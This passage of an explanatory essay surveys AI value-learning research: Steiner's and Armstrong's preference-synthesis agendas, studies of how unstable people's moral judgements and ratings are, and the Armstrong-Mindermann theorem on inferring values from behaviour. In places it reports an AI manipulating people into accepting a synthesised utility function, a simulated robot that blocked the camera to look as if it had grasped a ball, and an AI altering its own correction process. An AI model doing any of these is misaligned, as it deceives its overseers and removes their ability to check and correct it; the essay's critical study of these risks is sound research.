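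People who believe in true values can also avoid the strange dish. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong argues that some behaviour that looks like a Goodhart failure is optimal given what the system knows, and that it worries people because they know something relevant that they haven't told the system. Here, they may know that no meal can be 100 times better than an excellent one. If the system limits ratings to 10, the strange dish's average falls to 2.8 and the familiar dish wins. The familiar dish also wins if the system gives the tenth model a probability below about one in 200. So the meal example doesn't rule out true values. Steiner's approach is most useful when nobody knows what information is missing.

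Some ways of being cautious can also cause problems. Suppose nine models use only the diner's past ratings of flavours and give a pork dish 8, while the tenth takes account of the diner's religion and gives it −1,000. The median is 8, so a system using it would serve the pork instead of the familiar dish. Using the minimum avoids this mistake, but then one badly built model can rule out any option with a very low rating. Steiner suggests giving pessimistic ratings more weight than optimistic ones, or penalising options that some models rate far higher than others do, but doesn't settle on a formula.

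A system could also ask the diner what they want. A commenter on *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”*, a post by Steiner, proposed that a system could look for cases where reasonable models disagree and keep asking people about them until the disagreement was small enough. Steiner replied that people give contradictory answers about unfamiliar situations and haven't spent nearly enough time thinking about them. This is a good reason not to rely on quick answers about the distant future, but a system can still reasonably ask somebody what they want for dinner. For harder questions, Steiner's objection could equally be a reason to help people think for longer, as the judgement-first route recommends.

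### When every option is new

Steiner uses the term "domain of validity" for the range of situations in which different reasonable models of a person's values still roughly agree. For example, one model might be that somebody wants to be healthy, and another that they want their organs to keep working as they do now. Today, exercise and medicine serve both goals. If technology made it possible to replace most of the body with machinery, doing so might serve the first goal but would conflict with the second.

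*Arguments for moral indefinability* similarly argues that we have no reason to expect moral principles to give useful or even consistent answers to very new problems, such as those with much larger scope or more extreme trade-offs than people face in ordinary life.

Steiner wants AI systems to keep the world within this domain where possible. In a comment on *Goodhart*, the alignment researcher Steve Byrnes pointed out that sometimes every option may be outside it, because the future differs from the past, especially if people want AI to invent new technologies. Rejecting everything unfamiliar would prevent most of the benefits they hope for.

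Steiner's definition provides a partial answer, because it depends on whether the models agree about what people want, not on whether the situation has happened before. A new malaria vaccine would be unfamiliar, but almost any reasonable model of parents' values would rate it highly. By contrast, destructive uploading would copy someone's mind into a computer and destroy their brain in the process, and Steiner suspects that people's views on it could depend on the order in which they had read certain books.

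Byrnes's objection still applies when every available future includes something like uploading. Doing nothing may not help, since the world will change anyway. The system then has to decide which disagreements matter least, and Steiner has no worked-out method for this.

### Armstrong's plan to build a utility function

Armstrong published a related plan in 2019. Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes it as a form of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI does most of the work, but people have to supply the right assumptions. *Ultra-simplified research agenda*, Armstrong's short version, explains that people understand each other's minds instinctively but find it hard to explain how. Developers therefore have to build this understanding into an AI deliberately.

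Armstrong starts with "partial preferences", which are simple comparisons people make in their minds, such as preferring being rich to being poor, all else equal. The system finds them partly by considering how the person would answer short hypothetical questions. The questions have to be short because a long explanation could create a preference the person didn't have. The system weights each partial preference by its strength and combines them into one utility function. Armstrong describes this as constructing a person's values rather than discovering them, a view Steiner shares.

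Meta-preferences change the weights of other preferences. Suppose a smoker's desire for cigarettes has a weight of 6 and their desire to stay healthy has a weight of 5. A meta-preference against cravings, with a weight of 2, could reduce the weight of the desire for cigarettes to 4. Health would then outweigh cigarettes when the two conflict.

Armstrong gives a longer example in *Full toy model for preference learning*, in which a robot sorts blue eggs and red cubes from a conveyor belt into bins. It has strong preferences about which object goes in which bin, weaker ones about objects on the belt, and a meta-preference that only the bins should matter. The meta-preference is strong enough to cancel the preferences about the belt.

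Later, strange objects arrive that glow, float or change shape, and the robot can press a button to stop them. If it only cares about putting eggs and cubes in the right bins, it can ignore the strange objects and has no reason to press the button. If it also dislikes letting cubes leave the room unsorted, an object that might count as a cube could lower its reward. A cautious robot would then give up some of its usual rewards to press the button.

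Armstrong wants a utility function as the end result because it is more likely to stay stable when an AI system can modify itself. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that utility functions neglect the possibility that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can measure them. If somebody cares about both a friendship and a career, there may be no fact about how much of one is worth how much of the other, but Armstrong's method would still assign weights to both.

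Steiner prefers Armstrong's plan to most others, but argues in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”* that it relies on too many parts designed by hand. Researchers in image recognition spent years designing features for computers to look for, and then got much better results from large models that learned their own. Steiner expects the same to happen in value learning. A commenter on *Full toy model for preference learning* pointed out that people answering surveys find it hard to use one scale consistently for things that differ enormously in value, and may not know that they are doing it badly. A system that also learned from other evidence could allow for this.

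Steiner also worries that people often say things about how to combine or revise their preferences that would be disastrous if an AI system followed them. This problem also affects Steiner's own procedure, which uses people's meta-preferences to revise its rules. Learning from a detailed model of each person, instead of from separate answers, might help the system recognise careless remarks, though it would still have to decide which remarks count as careless.

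Armstrong's method removes preferences that depend on factual errors, but it isn't designed to make people more moral. If someone is selfish or bigoted, their utility function will reflect that. Armstrong also leaves open how to combine different people's functions.

People might also reject the result. Armstrong expects that if an AI system tells people what they really prefer, they will almost inevitably say no, partly because they dislike having values imposed on them. Armstrong suggests involving them in the process, but also suggests that developers who were confident the result was safe might want the AI to subtly manipulate people into accepting it. Such manipulation is very close to the AI paternalism that Bridgers and colleagues warned about, and it would make people's agreement nearly worthless as a check. A commenter added that people who discovered the manipulation would trust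 the system less.

### What nobody knows how to do

Steiner's procedure would be hard to build because several of its steps have no known algorithm. Nobody knows how to make a system favour models that describe people as having recognisable goals without forcing it into one fixed account of human nature. It's also unclear how to translate between models that divide the world differently. If one model represents a person's life as a series of activities and another as patterns in their nerve cells, the system has to work out which patterns correspond to dancing before it can compare the two models' ratings. And if the AI can change its own hardware or code, it may be able to change the process meant to correct it.

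*New year, new research agenda post* calls these steps miracles, as a reminder that they are missing. Steiner thinks they are possible, but says researchers couldn't yet design a satisfactory value learner even with unlimited computing power. Language models may offer a shortcut, because they can already describe meta-preferences in words. But Steiner noted in 2021 that it was hard to get a language model to use such a description to change how it modelled somebody. Telling a chatbot to treat someone's smoking as an addiction may change its replies without changing how it infers that person's other values.

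Developers can use the ideas behind the procedure without building it literally. *Goodhart* uses them to assess more practical methods by whether each can learn a wide range of values, take account of meta-preferences, avoid pushing the world into situations where people's values stop making sense, and avoid obvious harm. Careful human supervision does fairly well while people understand what the AI is doing, but it can fail badly when they don't. In one experiment, people trained a simulated robot to pick up a ball, and it learned to put its hand between the ball and the camera so that it only looked as if it had succeeded. Limiting how much an AI can change the world helps keep it in familiar situations, but doesn't help it learn which familiar actions are good.

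Steiner's preference for the robust-learning route also depends on having enough time to develop it. The agenda post gives even odds that superintelligent AI will arrive between 2031 and 2049. If such AI were likely very soon, Steiner would instead recommend trying to keep humans in control and hoping for the best.

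## How unstable people's stated values are

Whether people have settled values that either approach could learn depends partly on how often they contradict themselves, which questions they do it on, and whether they keep returning to the same answer. Psychologists had studied this for decades before anyone trained a language model on ratings.

### The same question in other words

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Of this group, 72% chose the first. Another group read the same options described by the number of deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die, while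 the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first. University staff and doctors showed the same reversal.

Each student saw only one version, but if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently if they had read the other one. Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, report that the reversal also appears when the same people answer both versions within a few minutes. The respondents were puzzled by their conflicting answers. Even after rereading the problems, they wanted the safe programme when they thought about lives saved and the gamble when they thought about deaths, but they also wanted to be consistent.

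This is awkward for the judgement-first route, because these people knew about the conflict and still couldn't say which answer was the mistake. But another of the pair's experiments supports the route. People made two choices at once, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most (73%) took the sure gain and gambled on the loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so it is $10 better whatever happens. When the researchers showed the combined bets to another group, everyone chose the better one.

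So better judgement helps when people recognise one framing of the problem as the right one. For the bets, adding up the money is an obvious choice. Kahneman and Tversky considered putting every problem into one standard form, but for the disease they could not say whether a health policy should count all deaths, deaths from disease, or only deaths from this disease. They advised asking the question in several ways to see whether the preference stays the same.

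People's stated preferences also depend on how they are asked. In *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic give the example of choosing between options and pricing them, which should produce the same ranking but often don't. Someone might choose a near-certain $4 over a 30% chance of $16, yet demand a higher price to give up the 30% chance. Similarly, a rater could pick one chatbot response in a direct comparison but give the other a higher score out of 100.

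Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, describes the view that people often construct a preference when asked for it, rather than reporting one they already had. If different ways of asking produce different rankings, it is unclear in what sense a preference exists. But a constructed preference need not be arbitrary. Someone who has never considered which of two patients should get a kidney can work out an answer from settled views about age and need, and might reach the same answer next week.

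### Asking again days later

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five. Participants rated each action on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not", and again six to eight days later. The researchers changed the characters' names to make the dilemmas harder to recognise. About 49% of the ratings changed, but only 14% crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the other way. Just over half of the participants crossed it on at least one dilemma.

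The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66. Helzer and colleagues had earlier found the same correlation for people's average answers, and called the judgements highly consistent. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong were more worried, because one person in seven would give the opposite verdict on a typical dilemma a week later. This much instability is tolerable when comparing groups of people, but not when deciding what one person values.

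Few of these changes look like moral learning. When 241 of the participants answered a third time, those who had crossed the midpoint before had about five times the others' odds of crossing it this time. Only 16% said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them, and these people made less than a fifth of the changes. Many of the others may have been close to undecided. The researchers also could not rule out that people would be steadier in real life than in an online survey about trolley problems.

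In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people the same questions repeatedly. In the larger of their two studies, 82 people chose which of two fictional patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the layout changed. People picked the patient they usually chose about 99% of the time in the three comparisons where nearly everybody agreed, and 86–88% of the time in the three controversial ones.

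Someone choosing by coin toss would score about 59% on this measure over 20 showings, so most people had a real leaning even on the hard comparisons. In one hard comparison, the choices split 53 to 47 overall, but the average person picked their usual patient 86% of the time. Most of that split must therefore have come from disagreement between people rather than from individuals changing their answers.

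Accidental choices explain little of the instability. When asked to confirm each choice, participants went back in fewer than 2% of cases. Their answers to the easy comparisons were also almost perfectly stable, although someone paying little attention could get those right too.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, they changed their answers 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and more often when each patient had several advantages over the other. The rate among the public may be higher, because these participants were probably more careful than the more than 800 others who passed the attention checks but completed fewer than three sessions.

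The researchers also fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session. For about half the participants, the models tended to become simpler over time, relying more on the features the person cared about most. These participants may have been getting tired and ignoring the other features, or working out what mattered to them. A developer should ignore the later answers in the first case and prefer them in the second, but the choices look the same in both.

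Instability also makes people harder to learn from. When Keswani and colleagues trained a separate AI model on each person's choices, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one.

### Ratings of AI responses

The kidney studies had repeated questions by design, while Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to search existing data for pairs of similar prompts that the same rater had scored. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They reported inconsistency in 136 of 683 pairs (20%) in PRISM and 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. The median rater was inconsistent on 56% of pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

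These figures probably overstate the problem. Only 65 of the 136 flagged PRISM pairs had identical responses, so in the other 71 the rater may have had good reason to score the two replies differently. The 56% is hard to reconcile with the 20% and much closer to the 55% rate in a larger set of about 44,000 pairs, which the team used as a robustness check. That set seems to match prompts without requiring the same response. In PluriHarms, 392 of the 673 pairs involved prompts that the team thought deserved different scores, such as one about how a school records grades and another about which personal details it keeps.

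The remaining 281 PluriHarms pairs are better evidence, since the team judged their prompts equivalent. In about 71% of these pairs, the two scores differed by at most 15 points. The result depended heavily on the topic. Only 5% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart to two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, compared with 24% for the two reactor prompts. All of these results come from only three pairs of prompts, and a follow-up survey had only 15 participants.

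The team also examined 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, response and AI model were the same. It attributed 25 to the rater having no opinion, 14 to opinions constructed on the spot, four to confusion or inattention, and one to a real but unsettled view. One rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. But most of the "no opinion" cases were greetings and thanks, and the team classed the content as value-laden in only four of the 44. The PRISM cases are therefore evidence that people score small talk erratically, but they give little information about how firmly people hold their values.

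For raters who never saw the same item twice, the team instead compared how much a rater's scores varied within one theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across the same number of prompts chosen at random from everything that person had rated. If the two are about equal, the theme makes no difference to the rater's scores, and the team takes this as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Most raters' scores varied less within themes than chance would predict.

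Prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A rater who gives 5 to a question about protecting medical records and 95 to a request for help stealing them will look less consistent than one who gives both a 50. Removing raters who look inconsistent could therefore remove some of the most careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering changes the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. But in simulations with panels of five raters, keeping only the more consistent half changed 17 verdicts and keeping only the less consistent half changed 11, so some verdicts were probably close.

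Their recommendation to measure consistency doesn't depend on these numbers. At a minimum, they suggest showing each rater 5–8% of their items again, at least 20 items later. They estimate this would add about $250 to the cost of a $5,000 project. For important datasets they would also reword some items, and for the most important ones they would retest raters after a week or two and interview some of them about how they understand words like "helpful". They would then exclude or give less weight to answers that fail the checks, but they say nobody knows yet whether this produces better reward models.

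*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest of this kind. Participants compared two chatbot answers to questions from their own chat histories. One answer drew on remembered facts about them. Ten people repeated their judgements three days later and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. Switching to "about the same" counted as a change. People kept their preference 74% of the time when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". This fits the kidney studies, where close calls were also less stable, but with so few comparisons the gap could be due to chance.

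### What people choose and what they say they want

If ratings are unstable, a developer might prefer to let people explain what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared written instructions with observed choices, using 267 people in the United States. Participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them, and then made 13 more choices themselves. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly predicted 74% of the later choices from the earlier ones and 71% from the instructions. With no information about the person, it predicted 65%, so neither source added much.

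Two earlier choices were enough to match the accuracy of the written instructions, as long as neither was between lotteries where one was obviously better. The instructions fell short partly because people struggled to put their preferences into words. Accuracy rose to 73% when Claude wrote the instructions from a person's choices instead.

The gap was largest for people whose choices broke a standard rule of decision theory, in a pattern named after the economist Maurice Allais. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 78% of people preferred a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $45, but 58% of another group preferred a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair divides both chances by four, so according to the rule, a person's preference shouldn't change. Among people who never showed such patterns, choices and instructions worked about equally well. For each additional pattern,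 up to four, accuracy was 4.1 percentage points lower from instructions and 2.6 points lower from choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people's preferences may simply be more complicated to describe.

People were also poor at judging which method suited them. When one method did better, only 56% had picked it, which is not clearly above chance.

The experiment somewhat favours choices over written instructions, because it measured success by how well further choices were predicted. If somebody writes "always take the higher average payout" and then doesn't, the instruction was a poor prediction, but it may still describe how they would like to choose. Lotteries are also very different from moral questions. Still, any system that learns from both choices and instructions has to resolve conflicts between them. When the two implied different choices, Claude followed the written instructions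 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time.

### What a changed answer can mean

Suppose a rater compares a blunt and a gentle reply to a message from the owner of a failing business, and prefers the blunt one on Monday but the gentle one on Thursday. The rater may have answered carelessly, have no opinion, have only a weak preference, or have an opinion that depends on context. These cases should be treated differently, but the two answers alone aren't enough to distinguish them.

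Carelessness is the easiest cause of inconsistency to check for. A careless rater will also make mistakes on obvious items and will correct many of them when asked to confirm. Simple remedies fix most carelessness, so it gives little support to either improving judgement or making the learning robust.

Separating no opinion from a weak one is much harder. A rater who picks at random will repeat their earlier answer half the time, and one who picks the blunt reply seven times in ten will do so 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Telling the two apart reliably would take well over 100 repeated comparisons, while Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 per rater. Offering a "don't know" option, which they note can change survey results dramatically, may be simpler.

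The robust-learning route handles weak opinions well because a model can accurately represent them as small differences in score. It can also ignore answers from raters who have no opinion. The judgement-first route could help these raters form one, but that would create a value rather than uncover an existing one. This may be worth doing for kidney allocation, but hardly for a trivial case like "Hello".

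To find opinions that depend on context, a developer has to vary the context deliberately. The rater may reliably want bluntness when the owner asks about the accounts and gentleness when the owner mentions not sleeping. Robust learning works best here, because the rater's judgement doesn't need correcting and a model that sees the whole message can learn both preferences.

But people could show the same pattern in the disease problem, reliably choosing one programme when they read about lives saved and the other when they read about deaths. Neither the data nor formal models of error will show that sleeplessness is a good reason to change an answer and that the word "saved" is not. Somebody has to judge which differences should matter. The raters are the obvious people to ask, which favours the judgement-first route, although Kahneman and Tversky's participants could not settle the question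 either.

### Keeping only the stable answers

One way to avoid these difficulties is to collect feedback only where answers are stable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did something close to this, training and testing its model on the 291 strong preferences out of 821 usable judgements. Such a filter loses almost nothing when it discards judgements about greetings and thank-yous.

For questions of value, training only on stable answers would remove many of the difficult trade-offs. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, people's choices between kidney patients were most stable when one patient was better on seven of the eight features. A model trained only on such cases could learn that people care about both years of life gained and dependent children, but not how many extra years outweigh having a dependent child. It would still score every patient, including in the hard cases, and the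 hospital would still have to give the kidney to someone.

The filter would also discard the answers of people who had changed their minds for good reasons. Because the more consistent raters in PluriHarms gave higher harm scores, a chatbot trained only on their answers would probably refuse more requests. Stable answers also aren't necessarily thoughtful. A rater who always picks the longer reply gives perfectly stable answers, and people who only read the "lives saved" version of the disease problem might too.

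It seems better to keep the unstable answers and record how unstable they are. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest making the reward model less certain where answers vary, so that the system trained on it can be more cautious there. A developer who wants to improve people's judgement first could use the same record to see where deliberation is worthwhile. The record could also be used to decide where to ask people for their reasons, which might reveal whether a rater whose answers had become simpler was tired or had made up their mind.

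## Whether mistakes can be told apart from values

A person eats cake on eight evenings out of ten and fruit on the other two. Every morning they say they want fruit that evening. A system that does their shopping has to work out which to buy.

One way to interpret a person's choices is to treat them as noisy evidence of what the person wants. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, someone who picks cake over fruit 80% of the time values cake ln 4, or about 1.39 points, more than fruit, because 1/(1 + exp(−1.39)) is about 0.8. Another way is to assume that cake within reach gets a temporary boost that isn't part of what the person values. If they value fruit 1 point more than cake and the boost is 2.39 points, cake within reach is 1.39 points ahead, so this temptation model also predicts that they pick cake 80% of the time.

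Both models give the same probability for each evening's choice, so observing more evenings can't show which model is right. The choices don't determine the size of the temptation either, because a 5-point lead for fruit with a temptation boost of 6.39 would fit them equally well. The morning remarks seem to favour the temptation model, but only if the system assumes that they reflect what the person values.

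Both approaches face the problem of telling mistakes apart from values. Developers who ask people for considered answers have already decided that calm answers are a better guide to values than impulsive ones. If developers instead accept answers as given, they still need a rule for inferring values from them, and most such rules treat some answers as mistakes.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

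The cake example is a small case of a general result, which Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person in two parts. The reward, R, is what the person wants, written as a number for each action in each situation. The planner, p, is everything that turns those wants into actions, including biases, habits and limited self-control. Applying the planner to the reward gives the person's behaviour, π:

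p(R) = π.

The learner has to infer a person's reward R from their policy π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner is given π in full, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation, so a shortage of data is not the problem. Even then, any reward fits the behaviour, because there is a planner that produces π whatever R is.

Three of the explanations that fit are especially simple. In the first, the cake eater is fully rational. The reward is 1 for whatever they do in each situation and 0 for everything else, and the planner picks the highest reward. On this account, they wanted cake on exactly the eight evenings when they ate it, and in the mornings they just wanted to say "fruit". In the second, they are fully anti-rational. The reward is −1 for whatever they do and the planner picks the lowest reward, so they hate everything they do and never manage to avoid it. In the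 third, they are indifferent. The reward is always zero, and the planner produces the same behaviour regardless of the reward.

All three predict the person perfectly, so further observation would never show which one is right. Acting on the wrong one could turn out very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the system does, there is some reward under which it falls short of the best outcome by at least half the worst possible shortfall. The system can't rule out that reward, because every reward fits the behaviour.

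Scientists also face endless explanations that fit their data, and they usually handle this by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann examined whether the same preference could tell mistakes apart from values, measuring an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

In any explanation that fits, running the planner on the reward produces the behaviour, so the explanation can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. Each of the three absurd explanations consists of that program plus a little extra, so each is about as short as an explanation can be. For example, if the program takes 10,000 lines of code, an instruction to produce the behaviour regardless of the reward might add five more.

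Finally, a reasonable explanation probably has to be longer, because it also includes how mistaken the person is in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, where an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, affects how much they will pay for something. A reasonable explanation would have to specify how much the number distorts each price, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this step but don't prove it.

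Another part of the result doesn't depend on that step. Any reasonable explanation can be changed by reversing every reward and having the planner aim for the opposite. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is the same and the program is hardly any longer. A preference for simplicity is therefore not enough to distinguish somebody who values fruit but gives in to cake from somebody who has the opposite values but aims for the opposite of what they value.

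Two possible ways around this argument don't help much. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so someone could invent a language in which the reasonable explanation is the single character "0", but they would have to know that explanation first. Another suggestion, requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, excludes the three absurd explanations but should allow others that divide the behaviour between the two parts.

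Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong that can't be learned from observation alone. In their example, Alice is playing poker and calls Bob's bet with a strong hand. She may want his money and think she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and take his confidence as a sign that his hand is even better. An observer who could read her reasoning might see that she calls when she puts her chance of winning above half, which would mean she wants the money, or below half, which would mean she wants to lose. But the observer would first have to know which part of her reasoning represents the chance of winning, and that takes another assumption. This gives some support to Steiner's claim that even the exact state of someone's brain would not determine what they value.

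### How far the theorem reaches

People work out what others want all the time, so the theorem can't mean that this is impossible. Armstrong and Mindermann think people can do it because they share normative assumptions. The practical question is whether a machine can acquire the same assumptions.

Speech is the obvious source, since the cake eater says they want fruit. But speaking is formally another action, so the cake eater could be fully rational and like saying "fruit". A system can reject that explanation if it assumes people usually mean what they say about their wants. This is a weak assumption, but it sometimes fails, for instance if the cake eater's doctor is listening. Armstrong and Mindermann also doubt that people's views of their own rationality are stable enough to rely on. They cite a study of the Allais problem in which some participants changed their minds about which answer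 was rational after hearing an argument for one of the answers.

The assumptions people share also have limits. In one study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

Large language models make the problem easier than it was in 2017. Their training text includes many descriptions of lapses, regrets and bad habits, so a model's answer about the cake eater will probably mention willpower and is very unlikely to suggest that the person hates everything they do. Instead of writing down each human bias by hand, a developer can treat as a mistake whatever most people would call a mistake.

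The theorem still applies, because the text is only more human behaviour and the rule comes from the developer, not from the data. But the theorem does not require a sufficient assumption to be complex, and this one is short and fairly easy to accept. The theorem is therefore a strong objection to learning values from behaviour with no assumptions, but a much weaker one to a developer who is willing to rely on ordinary human judgement.

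The rule works less well where people disagree about what counts as a mistake. If a devout patient refuses a blood transfusion, some people will think the patient is making a tragic mistake and others will think the patient is living by their values. The developer then has to decide whose judgement the model should report, and the model's answer may also depend on how the question describes the patient.

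### Learning how a person goes wrong

Before language models, researchers built their assumptions about human error in by hand. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modelled people who have false beliefs or give in to temptation. In their model of temptation, called hyperbolic discounting, a benefit that is d steps away counts for only

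1 / (1 + kd)

of its full value, where k measures how impatient the person is.

Suppose k is 1, each step is an hour, and cake is worth 5 points when eaten. Fruit is worth 1 point when eaten and another 6 an hour later, when the person feels better for it. Without discounting, fruit is worth 7 and cake 5. At the table, cake counts for 5 and fruit for 1 + 6/2, or 4, so the person chooses cake. Ten hours earlier, cake counts for 5/11, or about 0.45, and fruit for 1/11 + 6/12, or about 0.59, so the person prefers fruit. The same values produce both the morning remark and the evening choice.

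Evans and colleagues then inferred values from choices. Their program considered many combinations of values, beliefs, impatience and randomness, and calculated how probable each was from how likely it was to produce the observed choices. They tested it on a figure walking around a small map to find somewhere to eat. Over three trips, the walker ate twice at a doughnut chain and once at a vegetarian café, reached by a longer route that avoided a doughnut shop. A model without temptation implies that the walker prefers doughnuts. The new model gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker prefers the café, and 54% of the 50 people who saw the same trips also thought so.

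These figures are too close to 50% to show that the café is the right answer, but they show that many people don't simply count choices. The 0.59 also rose when the researchers assumed beforehand that the walker was less likely to be choosing very randomly.

People's explanations depended on what else they knew. One group had already seen the walker head for the café twice. When the walker then stopped for doughnuts on the way there, this group rated giving in to temptation as the most plausible explanation. Another group, which had seen no earlier trips, more often suggested that the walker preferred that doughnut shop or didn't know about a closer one.

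Designers have to make choices even when they model a single well-known bias. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) points out that hyperbolic discounting can be formalised in several ways. Its example is a gym membership that is worth buying only if the buyer exercises. Someone who doesn't foresee their laziness will buy it and then go home instead of exercising, while someone who does foresee it may not buy it. Designers who assume the wrong kind of person will misread what the purchase means.

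Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the bias from data. They simulated agents moving around grids that contained seven squares with rewards or penalties. Some agents were overconfident, short-sighted or easily tempted. A neural network, f, took the place of the planner, and training looked for the network settings θ and rewards R that made

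the sum over all grids of loss(f(grid, R; θ), observed behaviour)

as small as possible.

Because of the theorem, they also had to add assumptions. They assumed that an agent plans the same way in similar grids, and either that the learner knows the rewards in some of the grids or that the agent is close to rational. When they assumed the agent was close to rational, they began training with a network that imitated a perfectly rational agent.

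They measured how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner could collect by following the learned rewards. The average was 89.5% when the learner was given some of the rewards and 86.4% when it started from an assumption of near-rationality. Assuming noisy rationality gave 79.7%, and assuming perfect rationality gave 67.0%. For an agent that was rational apart from random noise, assuming perfect rationality gave only 8.5%.

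When the researchers removed the near-rational start, the average fell to 2.6%. Yet this version was the best at predicting what the agents would do in new grids. It predicted 72.4% of the perfectly rational agent's actions, compared with 63.6% for the version with the near-rational start. It had learned to predict the agents while learning almost nothing about what they wanted, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

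Learning the bias also introduced errors, because the neural network was an imprecise planner. For a perfectly rational agent, an exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward, while learned planners recovered about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning biases, at least with the networks of the time, and that developers needed both data and known facts about human error.

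Each project studies one agent at a time, so neither treats disagreement between people as error. Both reinterpret some of the agent's choices as lapses, and these reinterpretations are only as reliable as the assumptions about lapses behind them.

### What raters know and believe

Training on raters' comparisons raises a narrower question, which is whether the raters understood what they were judging. One common approach gives each rater a competence, β, and adds it to the Bradley-Terry formula:

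P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B)))).

If A is 1.39 points ahead, a rater with a competence of 1 picks it 80% of the time, and one with a competence of 2 does so 94% of the time. A rater with a competence of 0 picks at random. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* derives a method for learning competences and scores together under a model of this kind. The method is aimed at crowdworkers who lack knowledge or click quickly to earn more.

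The reversal from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies here. Changing the sign of every competence and every score leaves all the predictions the same, so we can't tell from the votes whether the raters are mostly competent or mostly perverse. Assuming that most are competent is sensible, but the formula will then give a low or negative competence to somebody who sincerely prefers what the others dislike, and so treat their disagreement as error.

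*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the formula by how well a rater's answer is likely to match that rater's own preferences. In a setting where raters were likely to be unreliable, the resulting models gave more weight to factual accuracy than models from existing methods did. Because the standard is the rater's own preferences, an unusual taste need not count as a mistake. But the developer has to estimate when raters can't judge a question well, and it is less clear what that means when the question is about values.

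Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, go further and model what a rater thinks the AI has done. They assume that people judge an output by its features, giving each a positive or negative weight. The output's true value and the rater's feedback use the same weights but different amounts:

true value = sum of (actual amount of each feature × its weight)

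feedback = sum of (amount the rater believes is there × its weight).

A simplified version of one of their examples, about code with vulnerabilities, shows the idea. Two programs both work, and both contain the same security hole. The rater notices the hole in the first program and scores it −3, but misses it in the second and scores that one 5. A learner that ignores the rater's beliefs would probably treat the difference as noise, because the two programs have the same features. A learner that is told what the rater noticed can infer that working code is worth 5 and a hole is worth −8, and can then correct the second score to −3 without asking the rater again.

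This works because the rater noticed a hole at least once. If the rater had never noticed one, any weight for holes would fit their feedback, including a positive weight that rewards insecure code. Lang and Forré prove more generally that feedback determines the rater's true values when the rater's beliefs about the examples vary enough to separate all the features that matter. For cases where the beliefs don't vary enough, Lang and Forré calculate exactly what remains ambiguous.

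Lang and Forré's method corrects beliefs about facts and leaves the rater's values alone, so it doesn't discard disagreement as error. It needs a good model of the rater's beliefs, which the mathematics can't supply. They show that a trivial model with a single feature, "goodness", is useless because it can represent any feedback alongside any true values. They also show that the model need not be exact, as long as it can represent everything the correct one could, and propose building it from the internal representations of large AI models. The work is theoretical and doesn't test the method with real raters.

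### Weighting raters by reliability

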